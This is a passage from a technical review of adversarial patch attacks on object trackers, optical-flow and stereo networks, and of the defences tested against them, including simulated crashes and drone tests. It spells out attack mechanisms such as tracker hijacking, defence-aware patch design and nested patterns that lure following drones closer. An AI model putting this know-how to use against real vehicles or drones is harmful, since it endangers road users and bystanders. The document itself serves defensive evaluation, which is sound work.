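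Jia and colleagues conclude that a patch would need a success rate above 98% per frame, which they say no existing attack had achieved. If failures are independent, even 98% is too low. A patch that works in 59 frames out of 60 has a 36% chance of getting through 60 frames in a row, and one that works in 90% of frames has a chance of about 0.2%. Real failures tend to cluster, since a patch that works from one viewpoint will probably work from the next, so the true chances may be higher. The delay is still a strong protection against patches that only hide objects.

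The paper's own attack, tracker hijacking, gets around the delay by corrupting the velocity in the track. The patch makes the detector miss the car and report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker links this false box to the car's track and estimates that the car is moving sideways, so the track then drifts away on its own.

As an illustration, suppose the car's box is 100 pixels wide and the tracker links two boxes only if their shared area is at least 0.3 of the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size, one can be shifted sideways from the other by up to about 54 pixels and the tracker will still link them.

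1. In the first attacked frame, the false box pulls the track 30 pixels to the side and gives it a speed of 15 pixels per frame.
2. By the next frame, the predicted box is 45 pixels off. If the patch now fails, the tracker links the real car to its old track and recovers.
3. If the patch hides the car in that frame too, the prediction is 60 pixels off by the third frame. The real car no longer matches, and the hijacking has succeeded even if the patch never works again.

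After that, both delays help the attacker. The false track can last another 60 frames, during which a parked car may seem to be pulling out into the road. The tracker takes 6 frames to give the real car a new track, so a car directly ahead could go untracked for a fifth of a second.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 real driving clips, using the detector YOLOv3. Hijacking took two to three attacked frames on average, and almost always succeeded with three. With a single attacked frame, it succeeded in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much weight the Kalman filter gave new detections. Hijacking was easier for cars parked at the roadside, because the false motion was opposite to their apparent motion. An attack that only hid the car succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted as long as the track's full lifetime.

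The tests also included a shorter memory, in which tracks expire after 5 missed frames. This limits a false track to a sixth of a second, but it also lets a patch delete a real object's track by hiding the object for only 5 frames.

All these results come from edited video, and the attack computes a new pattern for each frame. It creates a false box in the first frame and can then hide the car. A printed patch has a fixed pattern, so changes in distance and angle alone would have to produce these effects in the right order. Jia and colleagues also hand-picked the 20 clips from 100 as suitable for the attack. The finding that three frames are enough shows a weakness in the tracker, but not how often a printed patch could exploit it.

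*ControlLoc* (2024) is a later hijacking attack designed for the physical world. Some attacks on tracking need no pattern. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), the way objects move makes the tracker confuse their identities. Defences that protect only the detector wouldn't stop this attack.

### Single-object tracking and the search area

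A single-object tracker follows one target that the user selects. It normally looks for the target near its last known position, so its result in each frame depends on earlier frames. According to *Banshee* (2026), a study of an acoustic attack on camera drones, the tracker SiamRPN also penalises candidates that are far from that position or have changed size abruptly. Such rules help the tracker ignore a distracting object elsewhere in the image, but they can also keep it from finding the target again after a mistake.

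In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) attacked GOTURN, a network that searches for its target in an area twice as wide and twice as high as the target's last bounding box. They used the network's weights to optimise poster textures in a simulator so that GOTURN would lose a person walking past the poster.

Of the several objectives compared, making the predicted box shrink gave the strongest attack. A smaller box leads to a smaller search area in the next frame, so the person soon walks out of it. Textures that made the box grow caused errors while the person was in front of the poster, but GOTURN usually recovered afterwards because the person was still inside the enlarged search area. The effective textures contained dark striped patches, which GOTURN tracked instead of the person. Someone who completely covered the patch could make GOTURN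 track them again, but it returned to the patch when they moved away.

For the real-world test, Wiyatno and Xu showed the textures mostly on a television and filmed people with a drone's camera. They sorted the recordings by hand. A result was strong if the tracker jumped to the texture and stayed there, and weak if it tended to return to the person.

| Drone | Strong | Weak | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
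| Stationary | 57 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Following the person | 6 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

The attack was less than half as successful when the drone was following the person. Wiyatno and Xu explain that the drone's momentum often kept the camera moving until the tracker found the person again. Motion blur and changing reflections on the poster also weakened the pattern. A test with a fixed camera would have overestimated the risk to a drone that follows a person.

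Even the stationary test favoured the attacker. The researchers corrected the camera's colours for the lighting before each test, although they call this step optional. They had also trained the tracker partly on simulated people, and suspect that the stripes may resemble these people. In simulation, a poster half the size failed, and versions of GOTURN with fewer weights usually recovered.

### Hijacking with projected light

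Muller, Man and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, attacked SiamRPN and two other Siamese trackers. Siamese trackers compare each new frame with a stored picture of the target. Their attack, AttrackZone, uses a projector to cast changing noise onto surfaces in the scene and pull the target's box to a chosen place.

AttrackZone is not a passive patch, and its noise is not really localised. The noise covered about 62% of the camera's view in successful real-world tests and more than 80% in edited and simulated video. In the edited video, it changed pixels by no more than about 15 of 255 brightness levels, so those tests are closer to full-image noise than to a patch.

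Success rates were 93% to 100% on edited video and 87% to 93% in a driving simulator. In real streets and buildings they averaged 89% when the researchers had prepared the noise for a known route, and 81% when they computed it during the attack. These averages come from few tests, and some of the rates don't fit the number of tests reported. For example, one rate is 71.4%, which is five out of seven, but the paper describes nine prepared attacks for each tracker.

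Most successful attacks took between 10 and 100 frames, or 0.3 to 3 seconds. That is longer than the two or three frames in the multi-object tests, but the figures measure different things. Jia and colleagues counted the frames needed to break the link between a car and its track, while Muller and colleagues counted the frames until the box met the attacker's goal, such as no longer overlapping its original position.

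A Kalman filter would smooth out random jumps in a box's position, so AttrackZone tests each pattern against such a filter and discards the pattern if the filter changes the result too much. The attacker can also divide a large movement into small steps. Checks for smooth motion therefore slow the attack, but they don't stop a box that drifts at a believable speed. The projector is a bigger limitation, because it needs nearby surfaces and enough darkness. The researchers ran their street tests at night, and half of the failures with prepared noise occurred because other lights, such as tail lights, washed out the projection.

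### A pattern that draws a drone closer

In the drone test by Wiyatno and Xu, the poster stayed in one place while the person walked on. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) put the pattern on an umbrella that the person carries, so a drone following the person keeps the pattern in view. The attack makes the box around the target shrink, as it normally would when a person walks away, rather than making the drone lose its target.

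Many following drones judge distance by the size of the box and move until it has its original size again. At the start, a person of height s_h at distance d₀ has a height of f·s_h/d₀ in the image, where f is the focal length. Suppose the tracker reports a box that is r times as high as an umbrella of height s_u. The drone comes to rest at the distance d where

r·f·s_u/d = f·s_h/d₀, so d = r·(s_u/s_h)·d₀

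If the umbrella is 0.6 times as tall as the person and the reported box is half as tall as the umbrella, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops 3.6 metres away.

With a constant r, the drone gets closer but then stops, so r has to fall during the approach to bring it closer still. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the approach during optimisation and set smaller target boxes for shorter distances. The resulting pattern is nested, with smaller details that the tracker can lock onto as they become visible. Memory and movement both prolong this attack, because each error brings the camera to a place where the pattern works better.

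They tested four trackers whose weights they had, first on video with simulated umbrellas. The score is the share of frames in which the tracker reported a small, confident box inside the umbrella, averaged over different thresholds. Umbrellas optimised with the simulated approach scored 53.6%, and those optimised without it scored 33.9%. A photograph of the tracked person, pasted onto the umbrella, scored 36.0%, so optimisation without the simulated approach did no better on average than a picture. With a new person in a new place, the photograph scored 12.6% and the full attack scored 34.0%.

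In the physical tests of these trackers, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size. The two umbrellas optimised with the simulated approach brought the drone within half a metre every time. The four optimised without that simulation never did, although they brought it within 6 metres in almost every trial. Some of these successes mean little, because the trials began at seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. If the distances were evenly spaced, four of the seven were already within 9 metres, the range Xie and colleagues set for catching a drone with a net. Carrying the drone by hand also leaves out the momentum that helped the tracker recover in the study by Wiyatno and Xu.

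The flights with three commercial drones don't have this weakness. Xie and colleagues had no access to the drones' software, and made ten flights with each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

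Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, so holding up an umbrella isn't enough to cause the effect. The successful pattern was made without the simulated approach. Such patterns also transferred better between the four known trackers, scoring 13.1% on average compared with 4.0% for the nested ones. The successful pattern looks like a standing person, so an ordinary picture of a small person would be a good comparison to test on the commercial drones. If the picture worked as well, the weakness would lie in judging distance from the size of a box, and an attacker wouldn't need an adversarial pattern.

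As the DJI Mini 4 Pro descended towards the umbrella, the tracking box on the remote control's screen shrank onto a small part of the umbrella, which supports the proposed mechanism. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed more easily because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's state.

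## Tests of defences

Researchers have tried two defences on optical flow that look for a patch in the image and erase it before running the network. Both process every frame, with or without a patch, and sometimes erase parts of the real scene. A fair test therefore has to include frames without a patch. It also has to use patches designed to defeat the defence.

### Finding and erasing the patch

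Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), which Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2019) developed for image classifiers, relies on the sharp colour changes that most optimised patches contain. It measures the gradient at each pixel, meaning how quickly the image changes there, and rescales the values so that the strongest gradient in the image is 1 and the weakest is 0. Then it divides the image into overlapping blocks and looks for blocks full of strong gradients. The rule is to mark pixel i if, for at least one block B that contains it,

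average of Ḡ over B > t

where Ḡ is the rescaled gradient and t a threshold. Scheurer and colleagues used blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and a threshold of 0.15. (They write a sum instead of an average, but the sum would exceed 0.15 in almost any block.) LGS darkens the marked pixels according to their gradient. At their settings, a marked pixel turns black if its gradient is more than about 7% of the strongest one in the image.

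Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP), by Anand, Gokul and colleagues (2020), uses second derivatives. It rechecks each marked pixel and fills in those still marked with colours from their surroundings. The result looks more natural than the black areas that LGS leaves.

Anand and colleagues tested both defences in a system that recognises actions from optical flow, and reported that ILP improved the system's accuracy under attack. Scheurer and colleagues point out that the patches were made without knowledge of the defences. The results were also for the whole recognition system, so they didn't show how the defences affected the flow itself.

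### The cost on ordinary frames

Scheurer and colleagues measured the flow directly, using seven networks on KITTI. These are the end-point errors (EPE) on frames without a patch:

| Network | No defence | LGS | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 16.46 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 | 13.13 | 12.77 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 24.74 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 14.52 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
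| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.30 |

Both defences made every network less accurate. The errors of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer more than doubled, although each rose by less than a pixel. The defences erase strong gradients, which also occur at the edges of real objects, and this removes detail the network needs for matching. In one example, RAFT with LGS got a car's motion badly wrong in a frame without a patch.

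The settings may have made this harm greater than necessary. Scheurer and colleagues chose them by testing the defences on FlowNetC, the network that needs the most protection. Their threshold for ILP was also lower than the 0.25 that Anand and colleagues had used, so it marked more of the image. A higher threshold might have harmed RAFT less.

### Testing with patches that take the defence into account

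An attacker who knows about a defence can design a patch around it. In a defence-aware test, the optimiser works on the whole system, including the defence, so it can find patterns that still have an effect after the defence has processed the image. Scheurer and colleagues, who ran the first defence-aware attacks on optical flow, report that LGS had already failed such a test for image classifiers.

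Such a test can easily be too weak. Optimisation relies on gradients, which describe how the network's output responds to small changes in the patch, and steps such as thresholding and inpainting don't provide useful ones. The search can then miss strong patches, so testers have to adapt it to the defence and try several settings. For FlowNetC with ILP, ten settings produced patches that moved the output by 3 to 57 pixels. Half of the settings produced patches that did less damage than an ordinary one, so a tester who had tried only one of those settings would have concluded that ILP works.

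The next table gives the average shift in each network's output, in pixels, excluding the area under the patch. The baseline is the output of the same network, with the same defence, on clean frames.

| Network | No defence, ordinary patch | LGS, ordinary patch | LGS, LGS-aware patch | ILP, ordinary patch | ILP, ILP-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
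| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

For FlowNetC, LGS removed 95% of the shift that an ordinary patch caused, but an LGS-aware patch restored much of it. ILP did worse against an ILP-aware patch, which shifted the output three quarters as far as an ordinary patch did with no defence. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use, because LGS-aware patches also shifted FlowNetC's output by 23 pixels when ILP was the defence.

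The other six networks did worse with a defence than without one, even against ordinary patches. RAFT's shift more than quadrupled. Defence-aware patches hardly increased it further, so evasion of the defence can't explain RAFT's larger shift.

### Why a checkerboard works as well as an optimised patch

Scheurer and colleagues noticed that the patches made to attack defended versions of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer contained fine, noisy detail. This was unexpected, because the optimiser should have favoured smooth patches that the defences would not detect. They suspected that the noisy patches worked by triggering the defence, and tested this with their hand-drawn checkerboard, which has very strong gradients.

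The checkerboard shifted the output of undefended RAFT by only 0.19 pixels, but it shifted the output by 1.45 pixels with LGS and 1.53 with ILP, about the same as the optimised patches did. GMA and FlowFormer gave similar results.

The rescaling step could explain this. Suppose the strongest gradient in a street scene is 100 brightness levels per pixel, and a block at the edge of a car has an average gradient of 20. The rescaled average is 0.2, which is above the threshold, so LGS darkens the edge of the car. If a checkerboard with gradients of 200 enters the scene, the car's rescaled average drops to 0.1, which is below the threshold, and LGS no longer darkens the edge. The flow around the car changes because LGS has stopped damaging that part of the image.

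The errors against the true flow support this. RAFT with ILP had an error of 1.36 pixels on clean frames and 0.70 with the checkerboard in view, close to the 0.63 of RAFT without a defence.

### How far the metric drives the result

A shift from the clean output counts as a failure even if the new output is better. For RAFT with a defence, much of the shift is an improvement of this kind. The same attacks look different when measured by EPE against the true flow:

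| Network | No defence, ordinary patch | LGS, LGS-aware patch | ILP, ILP-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 84.48 | 34.41 | 65.02 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 12.64 | 11.68 | 12.31 |
| SpyNet | 25.11 | 25.28 | 25.29 |
| PWC-Net | 15.27 | 15.43 | 15.65 |
| RAFT | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| FlowFormer | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

By this measure, ILP slightly helps RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer under attack. The finding that the defences make these networks less robust therefore depends on the metric.

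RAFT's results with ILP support the advice against using the defences on these networks. With ILP, RAFT has an error of 1.36 pixels even when there is no patch, compared with 0.80 pixels when a patch attacks RAFT without a defence. The defence therefore reduces accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop, and it does so on every frame.

FlowNetC benefits by both measures, at least with LGS. But its error under attack is still 34.41 pixels, compared with 12.64 for Robust FlowNetC, which needs no preprocessing defence because its larger receptive field and better training protect it.

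Results varied by dataset. On HD1K and Spring, as on KITTI, the defences generally made networks other than FlowNetC less accurate and less robust. On Sintel, the animated benchmark, they sometimes worked as intended. GMA was unusually vulnerable on Sintel's harder version, where LGS reduced the shift from an ordinary patch from 4.72 to 0.34 pixels and raised the error on clean frames by only 0.06. Scheurer and colleagues link the difference between datasets to very strong image gradients, which are distributed differently in real and highly detailed scenes than in older synthetic ones. A defence tuned on animated film could therefore work less well on real roads.

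### Retraining stereo networks

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct answers, to a network's training data. It often makes single-image networks less accurate on clean images. Wong and colleagues found that stereo networks could become more robust without this loss. They argue that a stereo network gets its precision from comparing the two views, and that retraining largely preserves this ability. Their attacks were faint perturbations over the whole image, so the result doesn't show that the method works against patches.

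Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training against patches by generating a pixel-optimised patch at every training step. The depth estimates of PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo became unusable, and a lower learning rate didn't help. Mocha stayed accurate on clean images but remained vulnerable to the PatchHunter pattern found earlier. Training on PatchHunter's attacks would have been more direct, but each search takes hundreds of steps, too many to repeat for every training batch.

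They then tried a cheaper method. At each step, a program drew a patch with dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, the three traits they consider most effective, and chose its other features at random. After 6,000 steps they tested the networks on the old patterns and ran PatchHunter again to look for new ones. The scores are the share of wrong pixels (D1):

| Test | PSMNet | RAFT-Stereo | Mocha |
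|---|---|---|---|
| Old pattern, before retraining | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.896 |
| Old pattern, after retraining | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.052 |
| New pattern, after retraining | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.285 |

Tested only against the old patterns, the defence would have looked almost perfect. The new search is a good defence-aware test because it needs only the network's outputs and doesn't rely on gradients, which can be missing or misleading. It found weaknesses to patterns not used in training. For example, a chessboard texture with widely spaced holes fooled PSMNet.

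The best patterns found by the same search scored about 0.85 before retraining and only about 0.3 afterwards. This is the most encouraging result so far for any defence against stereo patches, although Liu and colleagues rightly stress that the defence generalises poorly to new patterns. An attacker could still search a larger collection of patterns, and the retrained networks haven't been tested against printed ones. The clean error after retraining was between 2% and 6%, but without the figures from before, the effect on accuracy in ordinary scenes is unclear.

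### Averaging over shifted copies

Some defences need no retraining and don't look for a patch. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by a few pixels in every direction, compute the features of each copy, shift the features back and average them:

φ̂(x) = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ(φ(gᵢ(x)))

Here gᵢ shifts the image x, φ computes its features, and Aᵢ undoes the shift. With shifts of up to 2 pixels each way, N is 25. The real scene produces similar features in every copy, while the effect of a finely tuned perturbation should vary between copies and partly cancel.

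If the perturbation's effects on the 25 copies were uncorrelated and equally large, averaging would reduce them to 1/√25, or a fifth. In an image classifier, Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. With a correlation of ρ, the remaining fraction is

√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

which gives 0.36 for the lowest correlation and 0.66 for the highest. The averaging still helps, but much less than in the ideal case.

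The stereo test used PSMNet and iterative perturbations that changed each value by at most 0.005. The defence reduced the mean disparity error from 64 pixels to 18, but it only reduced the share of pixels with a wrong disparity from 85% to 71%. A simpler baseline that adds random noise to the input did slightly better in this test, with a mean error of 11 pixels and 70% of pixels wrong. For flow, the defence removed up to 29% of the error that a perturbation caused in RAFT.

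Lao and colleagues tested flow and stereo only with perturbations spread over the whole image, and ran their defence-aware attacks on classifiers. The method also may not stop patches, because averaging removes effects that differ between copies. A striped poster shifted by 2 pixels keeps its stripes, so its features would match in several places in every copy.

Defence-aware attacks raise the memory needed for one small image from 0.35 to 10.6 gigabytes, which has been cited as a reason they are impractical. But many graphics cards have that much memory, and a universal patch has to be optimised only once.

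### Checks against other frames, views and sensors

A system could also check whether the network's output makes sense. Xing and colleagues suggest combining stereo with single-image depth or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and watching for implausible changes in the depth map. Liu and colleagues also suggest lidar but note the added cost. Neither group tested these ideas, but the geometry shows what some of the checks could catch.

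A common check in stereo computes the disparity once starting from each image and rejects matches that disagree. A repeating pattern can cause wrong matches that pass this check. Suppose the pattern repeats every 28 pixels and the true disparity is 56. A pixel in column 500 of the left image should match column 444 in the right image but may match column 472 instead. Column 500 in the left image also looks like a good match for column 472 in the right, so if the network makes the same mistake in both directions, the two results agree.

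Checking depth estimates over time is more likely to work. Some repeating patterns make an object seem twice as far away at every distance. If a car drives at 50 km/h towards a poster with such a pattern, the poster seems to approach at 100 km/h, because the estimated distance falls from 40 metres to 37.2 as the true distance falls from 20 metres to 18.6. Software that knows the car's speed could detect the error if it also knew that the object was stationary. But a vehicle coming the other way at 50 km/h would produce the same measurements, so the software can't simply reject them.

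A separate sensor is the most promising option because a printed pattern has no obvious way to distort a laser's distance measurement. But in a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a car crashed into a vehicle with an adversarial texture even though the software merged several perception results before planning the route. Merging results helps only if at least one source detects the obstacle and the software gives that source enough weight.

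### Guarantees from masking

All the evidence so far comes from tested attacks, and a stronger one may exist. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size, whatever its pattern or position, can change certain outputs.

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, developed such a defence for networks that label every pixel. A simple version works like this:

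1. Cut the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest patch to be covered.
2. Make five versions of the image, each showing every fifth strip, so that each strip is visible in exactly one version. A separate network fills in the hidden parts.
3. Label each version and let the five results vote on every pixel.

A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring strips, so it can affect at most two of the five versions. If all five label a pixel "road" on the clean image, at least three will still do so after any such attack, and "road" will win the vote. In general, if a patch can affect T versions, the proof needs at least 2T + 1 versions in total.

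The guarantee covers only pixels on which all versions agree, and each version has to reconstruct most of the scene from a fifth of it. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, Yatsura and colleagues certified 46% of pixels against patches covering 0.5% of the image. Under their weaker guarantee, a patch can change the output, but the system will raise an alarm for the affected pixels. This guarantee covered 63% of pixels for patches covering 1% of the image, but the system can also raise false alarms on clean images.

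Such guarantees exist for segmentation, so they are possible for a dense output, one with a value for every pixel. A literature search in December 2026 found none for optical flow or disparity, though it may have missed some. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) certifies a video classifier against changes in the flow, but doesn't certify the flow itself.

Numbers such as disparities are unlikely to agree exactly, but the median could replace the vote. Suppose the five versions give disparities of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 pixels at one point in the image. An attacker who can change any two of them can move the median only as far as 38 or 42, so the defence would guarantee a range rather than a single value.

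Matching is harder because the patch appears in two images. If its position differs between the left and right views, it can overlap two different vertical strips in each. When each version shows the same strips from both views, the patch can affect up to four versions, so the proof would need nine, each showing a ninth of the image. Horizontal strips would avoid this in stereo, where the patch occupies the same rows in both views, but they may not help in optical flow, where the patch can move in any direction.

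The hidden areas are also harder to reconstruct. A network can often correctly fill the gap between two pieces of road with more road, but it can't measure the motion of texture it has generated separately for each frame. The five estimates would probably differ widely, and the guaranteed range might be too wide to use. Researchers are still working on patch certification, and *MRCert* (2026) is among the most recent examples, but they would have to solve this problem before extending it to flow or stereo.

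### What a sound defence test must report

Researchers testing a defence should report the error on clean frames, with and without the defence, and the error under a patch designed against the complete system. They should state how many attack settings they tried and how widely the results varied. They should also give the error against the true flow or disparity and the shift from the clean output. Scheurer and colleagues add that a defence for one part of a larger system needs results for that part. An action classifier might keep the right label because it relies on ordinary frames, even though the flow is useless.

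A defended network should be compared with the best available network without a defence. LGS improves FlowNetC, but anyone free to change the software would do better to switch to RAFT without a defence.

Tests should also include ordinary objects with strong or repeating patterns, such as fences, zebra crossings and striped lorries. These tests would show how often a defence erases something real, and whether retraining on patterned patches also helps with everyday surfaces that are hard to match. Running time matters too, since a camera that records ten frames per second leaves a tenth of a second to process each one.

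To support claims about physical attacks, a test has to keep the patch the same while the viewpoint changes. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes doing this in a digital reconstruction of a real scene, where researchers can control the viewpoint instead of optimising a new attack for each view. Shared data would make such tests easier to compare. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which covers patch defences more broadly, identifies the lack of patch datasets as a significant limit on developing defences.

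## Deployment risk: driving simulators and tests of real products

A patch does harm only if someone gets it in front of the camera, it changes the network's output, the error lasts long enough for the software to act on it, and the vehicle then makes a worse decision. Most digital and printed tests stop after the second step. The few studies that go further, to a simulated crash or a real drone, found that success in the early steps does not reliably predict the final outcome.

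### Time, distance and the decision to brake

A patch has an advantage at the first step because an attacker with a poster needs no access to the vehicle's software or image stream. A faint perturbation made for one pair of frames requires access to the stream, and an attacker with that access could probably interfere with the vehicle more directly.

However, the poster is in view only briefly. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 1.8 seconds, or 54 frames at 30 frames per second, to go from 30 metres away to 5 metres away. With KITTI's focal length, a poster one metre wide grows from 24 to 144 pixels during this approach. In half of the frames, the car is more than 17.5 metres away and the poster is at most 41 pixels wide.

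The attacker's goal determines how many of these frames matter. If the goal is to make a real obstacle look far away, the pattern has to work before the car needs to brake. A car at 50 km/h that brakes hard, at 6 m/s², needs 16 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. The pattern therefore has to work during the second or so in which the car goes from 30 to 16 metres from the obstacle. An error that starts at 10 metres, the longest distance in PatchHunter's vehicle test, comes too late, because the car should already be braking. Making a car brake for nothing could take far fewer frames. With the tracker settings that Jia and colleagues used, six frames, or a fifth of a second, are enough to create a new object.

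### A car covered in an adversarial texture

The largest reported effect of a stereo attack on driving comes from a simulation of an attack that Zhao and colleagues published in November 2025. The attack covers a whole car with a printed texture so that a stereo network in the vehicle behind it fails to separate the car from the background. Because the texture is on every panel, it stays in view from any direction, whereas a flat patch is hard to see from the side.

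Earlier attacks tried to push the object's depth to infinity. Zhao and colleagues argue that this leaves the object's outline in the depth map. Their "merging attack" gives the car the depth of its surroundings instead. The lower part of the car should match the road beside it, and the upper part should match the more distant scene behind it. With z for the average estimated depth of a region, the main objective is to minimise

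(z_car,upper − z_background,upper)² + (z_car,lower − z_background,lower)²

To optimise the texture, a program takes KITTI stereo pairs that contain a car and estimates the car's position and heading. It then draws a textured 3D model over the car in each image, from the viewpoint of the camera that took it.

The researchers tested the new texture in the CARLA simulator at distances of 3 to 30 metres, from all sides, and in varied light and weather. Their main score, the hiding error, is the share of the car's pixels whose estimated depth stands out from the background in the same row, so a lower score means a more successful attack. Across five stereo networks, the score was 0.57 to 0.79 for a plain car, 0.41 to 0.61 for two earlier patch attacks, and 0.06 to 0.08 for the new texture. A texture made for PSMNet also transferred well to other networks, scoring 0.09 on GA-Net and 0.13 on RAFT-Stereo.

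Drawing the car correctly in both views was essential. The hiding error was 0.67, no better than for a plain car, when the merging objective was used with the same viewpoint for both images. It was 0.41 with correct viewpoints and an ordinary hiding objective.

Under this score, a pixel stands out if its depth differs from the background by more than 20, but the paper gives no unit. If the unit is metres, a car 10 metres away in front of a wall at 25 metres counts as perfectly hidden even when the network measures both distances correctly. The comparison with a plain car only partly corrects for this.

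With RAFT-Stereo, the texture lowered the share of pixels that stood out from 79% to 8%, but by a second score it changed the estimated depth of only 57% of the car's pixels. The texture may also have changed the estimated depth of the surroundings, which would make the car stand out less without changing the car's own estimated depth.

### What a 1:30 model can show

For a physical test, Zhao and colleagues printed a 1:30 scale model of a sedan, applied the texture, and photographed it in 300 stereo pairs with two phones. The hiding error was 0.07 to 0.10 with the texture and 0.40 to 0.56 without it. It changed little between midday and sunset, between front and side views, or between distances given as 12 and 24 metres.

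These distances must be full-size equivalents, because a model sedan at this scale is about 6 centimetres wide and would cover fewer than four pixels at a real distance of 12 metres with KITTI's focal length. The camera spacing would also have to shrink, from KITTI's 54 centimetres to 1.8, which is hard to achieve with two phones that are each almost 8 centimetres wide. With a wider spacing, the disparities would be larger than those of a real car in front of KITTI's cameras.

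The model test shows that the texture can still work after being printed and photographed from several angles. It doesn't show how the texture would perform on a full-size car with windows, reflections, dirt and curved panels, and no vehicle drove towards the model. The collision results all come from simulation.

### From the depth map to a collision

Zhao and colleagues placed the textured car in front of a simulated vehicle that ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. With a plain car ahead, the vehicle slowed down and changed lanes. With the textured car ahead, it often kept its speed and hit the car. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

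| Stereo network | Patch, Liu, Zhai and colleagues | Patch, Cheng, Healey and Wu | Full-car texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| GA-Net | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| RAFT-Stereo | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| CREStereo | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| AnyStereo | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

A plain car and a car with a random texture caused no collisions, so the effect comes from the adversarial pattern. Zhao and colleagues don't report the number of runs, but unless it was tiny, the gap between the texture and the patches is too large to be chance. If each rate came from 100 runs, the true rate for RAFT-Stereo, measured at 0.62, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.72, so the differences between networks mean little. The texture covers far more of the car than a patch does, so the comparison is more useful for judging danger than for judging whose optimisation is better.

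The weak point is that the paper doesn't describe how it converts depth estimates into input for the planner. A stereo network outputs a distance for every pixel, while Apollo's planner takes a list of obstacles with positions and speeds. The result could depend on this conversion. If the software first detects cars in the left image and uses stereo only to measure their distance, it still detects a car when the depth is wrong. If it detects cars by grouping nearby points in the depth map, it misses any car that merges with the background.

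Zhao and colleagues write that they gave the planner perception results "after decision-level fusion", but they don't name the sources combined. A working lidar should have detected the car whatever its colours, so either the fused results didn't include lidar data or the fusion gave it too little weight. They also chose "representative scenes" for the test, and a different choice could change the rates. The experiment makes it credible that a stereo failure can cause a crash in software that depends on stereo, but it doesn't show how often a production car would crash.

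The attacker's plan is also odd, because it requires covering a car in a conspicuous texture and putting it where another vehicle will hit it. A person willing to block a road has simpler ways to cause an accident, which matters under the test that Gilmer and colleagues proposed.

### Stop signs that the software had already noticed

Research on object detection gives reason not to judge an attack by the network's errors alone. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined patches that hide stop signs from a detector. They printed signs from published attacks, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors still found them at each distance. They then reproduced these detection rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard speed controller.

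None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the best one had a success rate of 71% against the detector alone. The patches failed at the distances where the car had to decide whether to brake. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to stop, and one attack left the sign visible to the detector in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it in time.

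The 71% attack success rate overstates the patch's effect on the detector, YOLOv2. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Calculated the same way, the clean sign has an "attack success rate" of 66%, so the patch had barely worked on the detector itself. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

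The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. The simulated car normally braked at 6 m/s². When it braked more gently, at 3.4 m/s², one of the old attacks on YOLOv5 caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. Gentler braking has to start further from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the critical distances. An object of width L has a width of s = L·f/D pixels at distance D, where f is the focal length. If the car drives at a constant speed v and the camera records η frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of width is

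dF/ds = η·L·f / (v·s²)

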